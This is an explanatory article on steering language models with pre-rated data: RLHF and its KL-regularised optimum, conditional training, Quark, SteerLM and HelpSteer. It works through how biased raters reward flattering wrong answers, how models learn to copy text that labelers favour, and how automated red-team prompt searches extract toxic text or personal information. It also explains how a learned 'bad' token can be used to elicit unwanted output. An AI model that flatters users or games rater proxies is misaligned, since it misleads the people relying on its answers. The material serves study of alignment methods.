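# Steering language models from a dataset of rated samples instead of a learned reward model

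## Ratings, reward models and what each is for

Methods for steering from rated samples change how a language model responds by training it on a fixed set of outputs that already have ratings. Each rated sample consists of a prompt, a response and a rating, which can be a good or bad label, a score, several scores or a written comment. Developers can either show the model the ratings during training and ask for a high one later (conditional training), or use the ratings to set how strongly the model learns from each sample. Neither approach requires a reward model, which is a separate network that learns from ratings or comparisons to predict a score for any response, including responses nobody has rated.

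The more familiar technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model and then trains the language model to score well on it. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into an instruction-following assistant, and the technique became widely known with ChatGPT. The mathematics of RLHF is the easiest introduction to methods that skip the reward model, because the solution depends only on the original model and the scores.

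### Responses as probabilities

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and samples the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

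*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt and calls it a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. The policy is usually written π(y|x), the probability of response y to prompt x. The model before steering is the reference model, π0. Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, steering can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely.

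In a toy case, the only prompt is a question in which the user mentions a wrong guess at the answer. The reference model gives four kinds of response. Raters mark each response good or bad, and the chance of a good mark depends on the kind of response. The last two columns show what 1,000 samples would contain on average.

| Response | Reference probability | Chance of a good rating | Samples in 1,000 | Good ratings among them |
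|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 250 |
| B: correct, explained | 0.2 | 0.9 | 200 | 180 |
| C: flattering, wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| D: refusal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |

The raters cannot tell C from B. Of the 540 good ratings, 90 went to wrong answers, and nothing in the ratings distinguishes those 90 from the 180 given to B.

Raters like these are plausible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists flattery and over-agreement among the biases that enter preference data, often outside the criteria the labelers were given. Ziegler's team found a milder case when they trained models to summarise articles. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the labelers liked the result, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

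### Where ratings come from

Ratings originally come from people. A labeler can score a response from 1 to 5, or a chat user can press thumbs up or thumbs down. More often, developers ask people to pick the better of two responses or to rank several. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons after early trials in which people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

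Scores carry information that comparisons lack. Scores convert easily into comparisons; the builders of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, paired the best-scored response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Converting comparisons into scores is harder because a comparison gives only an order. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be wrong, in which case the preferred one is only less bad. Comparisons alone are therefore not enough for a method that depends on whether a response is good in absolute terms.

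Human judgements also vary a good deal from rater to rater. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. In the toy case, a 0.5 chance for response A can therefore mean that half the raters want more explanation or that each rater wavers, and the dataset looks the same either way.

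Software can replace human raters where a test exists. A program can check a final answer in mathematics against the known one, or check whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. A classifier is something between a test and a judgement. Ziegler and colleagues trained one on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative, and used its log odds that a text was positive in place of a human rating. Another language model can also do the rating, given instructions on how to judge, a set of written principles, or a rubric (a list of criteria made for the particular prompt). Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model ratings is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while model ratings have little noise but more bias. For example, models have been shown to prefer their own responses to those of other models. Consistent errors like this are harder to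 detect than noise because they don't make raters disagree.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard pipeline took its familiar form in InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs of outputs to compare.

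The reward model learns from those pairs. It is typically a language model with one small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number r(x,y). Training assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))))

In the Bradley–Terry model of preference, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.88. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability over all pairs.

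Developers can also train a reward model on good-or-bad ratings, without pairing samples. The network learns to predict the probability that each sample is rated good, much like models that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. With enough data from the toy case, its predictions would approach 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, matching the raters' judgments, including those of C.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The recipe spread because labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original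 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

At this stage, the score that the algorithm uses includes a penalty that grows as the policy's probability for a response rises above the reference model's. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In their style experiments, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style.

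### The objective and its optimum

Without the penalty, the goal would be to maximise the average reward, E[r]. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, and nobody wants a model that can write only one text, however good. In the toy case, B and C tie at 0.9, so every mixture of the two is optimal, including a model that only flatters.

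The KL-regularised objective adds the penalty, with a coefficient β > 0 that sets its price:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

The expectation runs over responses drawn from π, and the divergence is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x)·log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

with the sum over all responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The optimum of J has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and write both terms under one sum:

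J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · { log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β }

The reward can go inside the logarithm, since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). That puts the product π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) in the denominator. This product is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and define

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting π* gives

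J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Lambert gives the same argument in smaller steps, while *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective. That paper also states that the objective has the same form for human preferences and for automatically checked answers, and that only the source of r differs.

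The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the result, which is why scores learned from comparisons are good enough here. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability to anything, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small, which for most purposes is equivalent to zero.

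In the toy case, let the reward be the chance of a good rating. The optimum for three values of β is then:

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| B: correct, explained | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| C: flattering, wrong | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| D: refusal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average chance of a good rating | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
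| Share of correct answers (A and B) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

As β shrinks, the average rating keeps rising. The share of correct answers rises at first, as probability leaves the refusals, then falls below its starting point as probability moves from A to B and C. B stays twice as likely as C throughout, because their rewards are equal and the reference model made B twice as likely. Any protection the steered model has against flattery comes from the reference model, not the raters, and weakens as β shrinks.

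A different choice of reward gives the formula a second meaning. Let r be the logarithm of the chance of a good rating, and set β to 1. The exponential then undoes the logarithm, and

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·P(good|x,y) / P(good|x)

This is Bayes' rule. It gives the distribution of responses left after sampling from the reference model and keeping only those with a good rating. Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that RLHF is better understood as updating a prior belief on evidence than as maximising a reward. They also separate choosing a target distribution from producing a model that approximates it, two tasks that the RLHF pipeline combines. Reinforcement learning is one way to do the second task. Another is to learn from samples with good ratings, as conditional training does.

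### Scoring a dataset once and scoring every new output

Nobody computes π* directly except in toy cases, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes an iterative process instead, which samples responses from the policy, applies scores and penalties to them, updates the policy, and repeats. PPO is one approximate optimiser for this. The policy generates somewhat different text after each update, so the scores have to come from something that can score new text.

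For the style tasks in the 2019 experiments, people made 5,000 comparisons of four texts each, so they saw at most 20,000 continuations. The reward model then scored two million prompt–response pairs during reinforcement learning. In InstructGPT, the 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning had no human labels. This stage also requires a lot of hardware because it uses the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the reference model, and PPO adds a fourth network that estimates the expected reward.

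A scorer that labels a dataset once has a much smaller role. The developer samples a batch of responses, scores them with a checker, a judge or a classifier, stores the results and stops using the scorer. In rejection sampling, a common recipe, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best. Lambert counts a trained reward model among the prerequisites of that recipe, but the reward model never scores anything the policy writes during training. It only supplies a column of ratings beforehand, which human raters could have filled in instead.

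The phrase "without a reward model" is misleading. A rated dataset removes the need for a scorer during training, but the samples still have to be rated beforehand, and the network that would have been the scorer may well supply those ratings. The developer can no longer get a score for a response that isn't in the dataset.

How much this limits training depends on how far the policy moves from the rated samples. Reward models have a similar problem. They also learn from a fixed set of labels, and their predictions become less reliable as the policy moves away from the text that people judged. Ziegler and colleagues tried to address this by repeatedly collecting human labels on samples from the current policy and retraining the reward model as training went on. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time over the one whose reward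 model had seen only outputs of the original model. On the style tasks, the two policies did about equally well. A developer working from rated samples can likewise sample from the partly steered model and have people or a program rate the new responses before the next round of training, which still uses only rated responses.

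## Showing the model a rating and asking for a high one

Conditional training puts the rating into the text that the model reads. The developer scores every sample, turns the score into a token, places that token in front of the sample, and trains the model on the combined text with ordinary next-token prediction. When the model is in use, the software adds the token for a high rating to the prompt, and the model continues as it learned to after that token. Training needs no new loss function, no sampling from the model and no second network.

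With good-or-bad ratings, two tokens are enough. For numerical scores, the developer either picks a threshold and tags everything above it as good, or sorts the scores into bins and assigns each bin its own token. The token has to come before the response because a language model predicts from left to right. If the rating came after the response, the model would learn to predict the rating from the response, as a reward model does.

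### What the good token selects

Suppose the responses in the dataset are samples from the reference model π0. The chance that a sample is y and also gets a good mark is π0(y|x)·P(good|x,y). Dividing it by the share of all samples with a good mark gives the Bayes formula from the discussion of the KL-regularised optimum:

π(y|x,good) = π0(y|x)·P(good|x,y) / P(good|x)

Training moves the model towards this distribution. In the training data, only responses with good ratings follow the good token, and they occur in these proportions. Next-token training minimises the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the data. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With limited data and a limited network, the match is only approximate.

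In the toy case, 540 of the 1,000 samples have good ratings and 460 have bad ones. Counting each kind of response within the two groups gives what an ideal model would write after each token:

| Response | Reference model | After the good token | After the bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 50% | 46% | 54% |
| B: correct, explained | 20% | 33% | 4% |
| C: flattering, wrong | 10% | 17% | 2% |
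| D: refusal | 20% | 4% | 39% |

The good token raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 80%, because most of the refusals disappear. It also raises the share of flattering wrong answers from 10% to 17%, because the raters liked them. Response A is still the most common, since half of its many copies were rated good. A new rater would reject 31% of what the model writes after the good token.

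Conditional training therefore has the same target distribution as reinforcement learning with reward r = log P(good|x,y) and β = 1, and the two methods differ only in how they approach that distribution.

Other values of β raise P(good|x,y) to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5 this probability is squared, which gives the distribution of responses that two independent raters would both mark as good. In the toy case, the distribution is 34% A, 44% B, 22% C and less than 1% D. In reinforcement learning, the developer can lower β to favor good responses more strongly. A good token learned from single marks corresponds to β = 1, and a stronger preference requires several marks per response or a finer score.

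### The Bayesian reading

In the 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues, the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is then a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. The evidence can also be a simple rule. To prevent only cursing, it can be 1 for text without curse words and 0 for text with them. The posterior then gives cursing zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts.

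The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order, which explains why the two methods need different data. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), an average over the model's own samples, so it needs a way to score newly generated text. Supervised training minimises KL(π*‖π), an average over samples from the target. Samples with good ratings already are samples from the target, so conditional training needs no further scores. The results can also differ when the network can't match the target exactly. Minimising KL(π‖π*) mainly penalises producing text that is improbable under the target, while minimising KL(π*‖π) mainly penalises leaving out text that the target contains.

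Choosing a target is separate from approximating it, so either step can fail on its own. The 17% of flattering answers in the toy case result from the choice of target, and a larger network or a better optimiser would only reproduce them more accurately.

Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for language models. They argue that maximising reward without the KL term makes a model degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. Even for translation or summarisation, where one might want only the best version, they see two reasons to keep a full distribution over outputs: it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and procedures that draw on many samples do better than taking the single most probable output, which is often poor. They concede that their account doesn't explain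 some regularities in RLHF, such as average reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing training settings.

### From control codes to Quark

Developers used prefixes to control style and source before they used them for ratings. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from text with control codes in front. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Steerable by Design* that these codes came from things like the web address or Reddit forum where the text had appeared.

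In the same year, reinforcement learning researchers proposed a similar idea. An agent usually learns to predict how much reward each action will bring and then picks the best one. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) proposed instead that the agent take the reward as an input and learn to map it to an action. Kumar, Peng and Levine's *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) took the same approach. Decision Transformer (2021) applied it with the network architecture behind language models. The model learns from sequences of rewards, states and actions as if they were text. To use it, one requests a high reward and the model produces an action.

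Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, combined control codes, reward conditioning and the KL penalty to fine-tune GPT-2. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes continuations of the training prompts, a scorer rates them, and they go into a pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by score and cuts it into equal groups (five for toxicity and sentiment), each with its own token.
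3. The model trains on samples from all the groups, each with its group's token in front, under a penalty for straying from the original model's next-token probabilities.
4. The model writes new continuations after the token of the top group. The scorer rates them, they join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

In the main experiment, the scorer was Perspective, a commercial service from Google that estimates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. The original GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52% of the test prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%, and Quark's text stayed closer to the original in fluency. Perspective also supplied the training scores, so the human comparison is the better test. On prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, judges called each model's text less toxic than the other's in 12% of pairs. They found Quark's text more fluent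 in 28% of pairs and PPO's in 18%. In the sentiment experiment, the researchers gave the models negative prompts, and 47% of Quark's continuations were positive, compared with 43% for PPO and 19% for CTRL.

Quark removes the value network that PPO needs, but it doesn't work from a fixed dataset, because the scorer keeps rating new text throughout training. The prior in Bayes' rule is the distribution the data came from, so it improves as Quark adds better samples to the pool, and the token for the top fifth comes to mean better text. With a fixed dataset, that token would always mean the top fifth of the original samples.

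### Ratings from the first day of training

Developers normally pretrain a model on a large body of text and steer it afterwards. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether ratings work better when the model sees them throughout pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. There were three tasks, each with its own automatic scorer:

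| Task | Training text | Scorer | What lowers the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier trained on human-labelled comments | Probability that the text is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, which combines pattern rules with a network that recognises names | Items of personal information per character |
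| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a rule-based checker | Style violations per character |

Detoxify scored each training sentence once, and no person rated any of them. Detoxify is the closest thing here to a reward model, because it learned from human labels, but it was not used while the language model was being trained. The team notes that the labelling only has to be done once, because later training runs can reuse the labels.

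The scorers rated English sentence by sentence and code line by line. Each segment got its own good or bad token, so a document could switch between the two many times. For toxicity, the team reports that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token. The researchers left a random 1% of segments without a token, which slightly improved the model's general ability and barely affected its behaviour. To generate English text, they put the good token at the start and prevented the model from writing either token itself.

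They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways to use the same scores. Filtering discards documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest until the token budget is used up. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in poorly rated segments. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression use the scores to set how much the model learns from each segment.

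To measure behaviour, the team drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and rated them with the scorer used for the training data. As a rough measure of general ability, they estimated the KL divergence between each model and GPT-3, or a version of OpenAI's Codex for the code task. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, and it was still falling when training ended. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both measures at once in any of the three tasks.

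Filtering came closest and even produced the best style scores on code, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. The two regression methods improved behaviour only slightly and lowered ability considerably. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity and poorly on the other two tasks.

Conditional training did little harm to performance on most standard benchmarks. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the personal-information model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for ordinary pretraining. These gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. However, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, which tests whether generated code works, and filtering and both regression methods matched or beat conditional training there. The conditionally trained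 models also wrote somewhat less varied text.

The team then used InstructGPT to search for prompts that would make each model misbehave. The search ran for ten rounds, using the most successful prompts as examples for new ones. On toxicity and personal information, the average score over all the prompts found stayed up to ten times lower for conditional training than for ordinary pretraining, but it kept rising and showed no sign of levelling off.

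Results for the worst individual prompts are more mixed, and these prompts matter because an attacker needs only one that works. For toxicity, the best attack on the ordinary model drew responses with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. The good token made leaks of personal information rarer on average, but the best attack on the conditionally trained model, a list of made-up email addresses, scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the best attack on the ordinary model.

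### Pretraining against fine-tuning

The same paper compares this with the usual order, in which feedback comes last. Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of pretraining and fine-tuned them with ratings on the remaining 1.66 billion or roughly 300 million tokens. The average score for personal information was 0.0013 when the model saw ratings throughout, 0.0018 when it saw them only in the second half, and 0.0023 when it saw them only in the last tenth. An attacker needed ten rounds to get the model that saw ratings throughout to the level a fine-tuned model reached after one.

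The authors conclude that learning good behaviour from the outset works better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it, but the model with early ratings also saw far more of them, so the experiment can't show whether timing or quantity made the difference. Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because the two rating tokens were new to the model. Its performance dropped for about the first 100 million tokens of training after they were introduced, a third of the smaller fine-tuning budget. On the other hand, even that budget was a far larger share of training than developers usually devote to fine-tuning, so the gap might be wider in practice. The team also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't test against a well-tuned RLHF pipeline.

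### What later pretraining work found

Later experiments used larger models and different tags. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text that classifiers had scored for safety. A warning token was scattered through the unsafe passages, at 5% of positions, and never appeared in safe text. During generation, the decoding software keeps several candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token, instead of asking the model for a high rating. The probability the model assigns to that token is, in effect, its rating of its own text.

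The main test measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the models had gone through safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was about 8% for the model that had seen the warning token in pretraining and about 30% for a model that had seen it only in fine-tuning. The token may not account for the whole gap, because the second model had ordinary pretraining, while the first model's training also included rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals and moral education material. These additions alone had lowered the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

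Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started the same interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, with only safe text before that. When decoding used the warning token, the earliest start gave the safest models. With ordinary sampling, the base models and the instruction-tuned models were safest when the interventions started at 20% or 60%. A later start also means fewer tagged examples, so this study doesn't separate timing from quantity either. But if only quantity mattered, the earliest start should have given the safest models under both kinds of decoding.

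Tags can also describe things other than safety, such as where a document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models pretrained with each document's web address included. Putting Wikipedia's address in the prompt reduced the toxicity of their output more than it did for a model pretrained without addresses. Nobody had rated the documents, but the address carries information about how people write on a site, so it works as a crude rating.

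How much a tag speeds up learning seems to depend on how detailed it is. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that models trained with a web address or a finely graded quality score in front of each document needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion. Coarse labels in the same position made no noticeable difference. A pair of tokens meaning good and bad is about as coarse as a label can be, so it will probably steer the model but not speed up learning.

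Training with tags can also make a model worse at inferring information from a prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages whose hidden structure was known. Models trained with tags were worse than untagged models at inferring that structure from a short prompt, but better at tasks with long prompts. A tag gives the model information it would otherwise have to infer from the text, so the model gets less practice at inferring it. This matters for any model that people will also use without the tag.

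Castillo's team built on the 2023 work by replacing the two tokens with 844 features that describe the content of the coming text. The features reach the model through a separate channel, which the prompt can't overwrite. Steering through this channel resisted hostile prompts much better than ordinary prompting did, though an attacker who could write directly into the model's internals removed most of the steering effect. The features describe text without rating it, so somebody still has to decide which ones are desirable. Labelling also takes a lot of computation, so the team trained on a small dataset several times over. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining run.

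### The mode nobody wants

Conditional training teaches a model what follows the bad token as well as the good one. The 2023 team reported that their toxicity model tended to write toxic text after the bad token. Critics can fairly say that the method builds a switch for the behaviour the developer wants to remove. A user might find the token, a bug might insert it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can use it.

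Ordinary pretraining teaches the same text without a label. The reference distribution is an average of the two modes, weighted by how common good and bad ratings are:

π0(y|x) = P(good|x)·π(y|x,good) + P(bad|x)·π(y|x,bad)

In the toy case, 0.54 × 46% plus 0.46 × 54% gives back the 50% for response A. Conditional training therefore adds no new kind of response, but it makes the bad ones easier to elicit. Refusals make up 20% of the reference model's responses and 39% of responses after the bad token. The threshold determines how bad the responses after the bad token are. With the strict toxicity threshold, the bad token preceded about 95% of all sentences, most of them harmless.

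A developer can block the bad token in user input or delete it from the vocabulary before release. Either step stops users from using the token to get low-rated text, but what the model learned from such text remains in its weights, and a clever prompt or further training may bring it out.

The obvious alternative is to leave low-rated text out of the training data. Korbak and colleagues argue against this because such text also contains knowledge, and their filtered models lost more of their general ability on two of the three tasks. On HumanEval, however, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

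More surprisingly, some evidence suggests that filtering can reduce robustness. When Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest text, the success rate of harmful requests after fine-tuning rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. Sam and colleagues likewise found that pretraining on safe text alone produced the least safe base models. The largest improvements in the 2025 study came with rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so neither result shows that raw harmful text has to stay in the training data.

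Other researchers have tried to keep the knowledge without training a bad mode. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a model that receives toxic passages as context but gets no training signal to produce them. In a stronger variant, training lowers the probability of the most toxic tokens. The experiments mixed about 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit text into the last four billion training tokens of a one-billion-parameter model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) instead adds toxic text to pretraining on purpose, on the theory that a model with more examples represents toxicity more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress later.

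Whether to tag or delete text depends on what makes it undesirable. An insult is objectionable because of how it is written, and a model can learn from the rest of the page without ever repeating the insult. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because of the knowledge they contain, which the filter is meant to keep out of the model. Castillo's team cites work by O'Brien and colleagues that removes such dual-use knowledge from pretraining data so that a model is harder to fine-tune for harmful uses. A good token doesn't provide this protection, because the model still has the knowledge.

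## Several scores, written feedback and rated examples in the prompt

A single good-or-bad mark mixes together everything a rater noticed about a response. If the condition holds more than one rating, the developer can ask for each quality separately. In the toy case, suppose a program that knows the right answer checks the same 1,000 samples. Responses A and B pass, while C and D fail (a refusal contains no answer). The two marks give four possible conditions:

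| Condition | Samples in 1,000 | What an ideal model would write |
|---|---|---|
| Good, correct | 430 | 58% A, 42% B |
| Good, incorrect | 110 | 82% C, 18% D |
| Bad, correct | 270 | 93% A, 7% B |
| Bad, incorrect | 190 | 5% C, 95% D |

Flattering wrong answers made up 17% of the model's output after the "good" token alone, and they disappeared when the developer asked for "good, correct". The formula is the same, with the pair of marks replacing the single mark. The improvement comes from the checker, which has information the raters lacked. If the same raters had given separate marks for tone and accuracy, C would have scored well on both.

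### SteerLM: a string of scores as the condition

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, applied this idea to chat assistants at NVIDIA. They started from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had scored each response on 13 attributes. They kept seven, among them quality, helpfulness, toxicity and humor, and converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9. The recipe has four steps:

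1. A language model learns to read a prompt and a response and write out the scores, for example "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9". This model is the attribute predictor.
2. The predictor labels the training data, including 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons that has no attribute scores.
3. A new copy of the base model learns to write each response given the prompt and the predicted scores, with ordinary next-token prediction.
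4. That model writes new responses under requests for the top quality score. The predictor scores them, and the model trains again on these responses with the scores they actually received.

The relabelling in step 4 turns a failed attempt at a 9 into an example of, say, a 6. When using the model, the team set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. A user can also ask for a low score, as in the paper's example of a game character who is supposed to be rude.

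SteerLM removes the reinforcement learning from RLHF but keeps a learned scorer, which Dong and colleagues compare to RLHF's reward model. They use the scorer even on data that people had already scored, because it lets them add datasets without scores and smooths out noise, such as the difference between strict and lenient annotators. It can't smooth out an error that most annotators share, because it learns that error too.

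The follow-up work, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), shows the dependence on the predictor even more clearly. It collected 37,120 responses to about 10,500 prompts. About 200 annotators in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each response on its own instead of comparing pairs, so the work grew in proportion to the number of responses, whereas the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that number.

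The team then used these ratings to train the predictor, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with an added output for each of nine attributes. Apart from the number of outputs, this is the usual design of a reward model. The team trained the language model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, only on Open Assistant responses, so the HelpSteer ratings affected it only through the predictor. The team used the predictor only before that training began, because it dropped step 4, which had brought little benefit.

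### How well the scores steer

The main test was MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. SteerLM scored 7.54. The same model trained on the same responses without scores in front of them got 6.29. This is the cleanest comparison, since only the scores in the training data differ. A version trained with RLHF reached 7.21 and needed about five times as much computation, but it learned from HH-RLHF, so the difference could come from the method or the data. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers blind preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model in 62.9% of pairs, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

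It is harder to establish whether each score controls its own attribute. Wang and colleagues removed the scores one at a time and retrained. They report that every removal lowered both the MT Bench result and the measure meant for the missing attribute. The model without complexity scores wrote the simplest text of the five, and the one without verbosity scores wrote the shortest. The effect was less specific for correctness. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.561 to 0.547 without the correctness score, but it fell further, to 0.522, without the verbosity score. It rose to 0.575 without the helpfulness score, which the team takes as a sign that training for helpfulness alone, as RLHF commonly does, may reduce accuracy somewhat.

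Correlation in the data may explain part of this. Correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.85, so they carry much of the same information, while verbosity and complexity correlate with helpfulness at only about 0.25.

Setting a higher verbosity score in the prompt at inference time increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity score across its whole range increased the estimated reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

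### Rare and impossible combinations

Each additional score divides the dataset more finely. Five scores with five levels allow 3,125 combinations, so HelpSteer has an average of about 12 responses per combination. Because the scores are correlated, the responses cluster in a few combinations and leave others empty. SteerLM's original seven attributes with ten levels allow ten million combinations, far more than the number of conversations in the dataset.

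If a combination of scores never occurs in the dataset, the Bayes formula for the target distribution is undefined, because it divides zero by zero. Training therefore does not directly constrain what the model writes when that combination is requested, and the output depends on how the network generalises from neighbouring combinations. A model asked for both high brevity and high detail might compromise between them or ignore one of the two scores.

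Developers routinely make such requests. In the HelpSteer experiments, the default request was a 4 for both complexity and verbosity, while annotated responses averaged 1.4 and 1.5. The requested complexity score was about three standard deviations above the mean. The good MT Bench result suggests that the model still responded well, but it doesn't show that its responses would have earned the requested scores. In step 4, Dong and colleagues were more careful and requested only combinations of scores that had occurred in the data with a quality of 9.

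Some objectives conflict however much data there is. When a prompt asks for something dangerous, the most helpful response is rarely the most harmless one. The best available combinations of scores form a Pareto front, where raising one score means lowering another. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by training a model on responses with one score per objective written into the prompt. To use the model, a person supplies weights for the objectives, and a formula converts them into target scores near the front. The original data contain few examples in that region, so an extra round of training adds some of the model's own responses. One trained model can then serve people with different priorities. The method replaces reinforcement learning but still relies on trained reward models to supply the scores.

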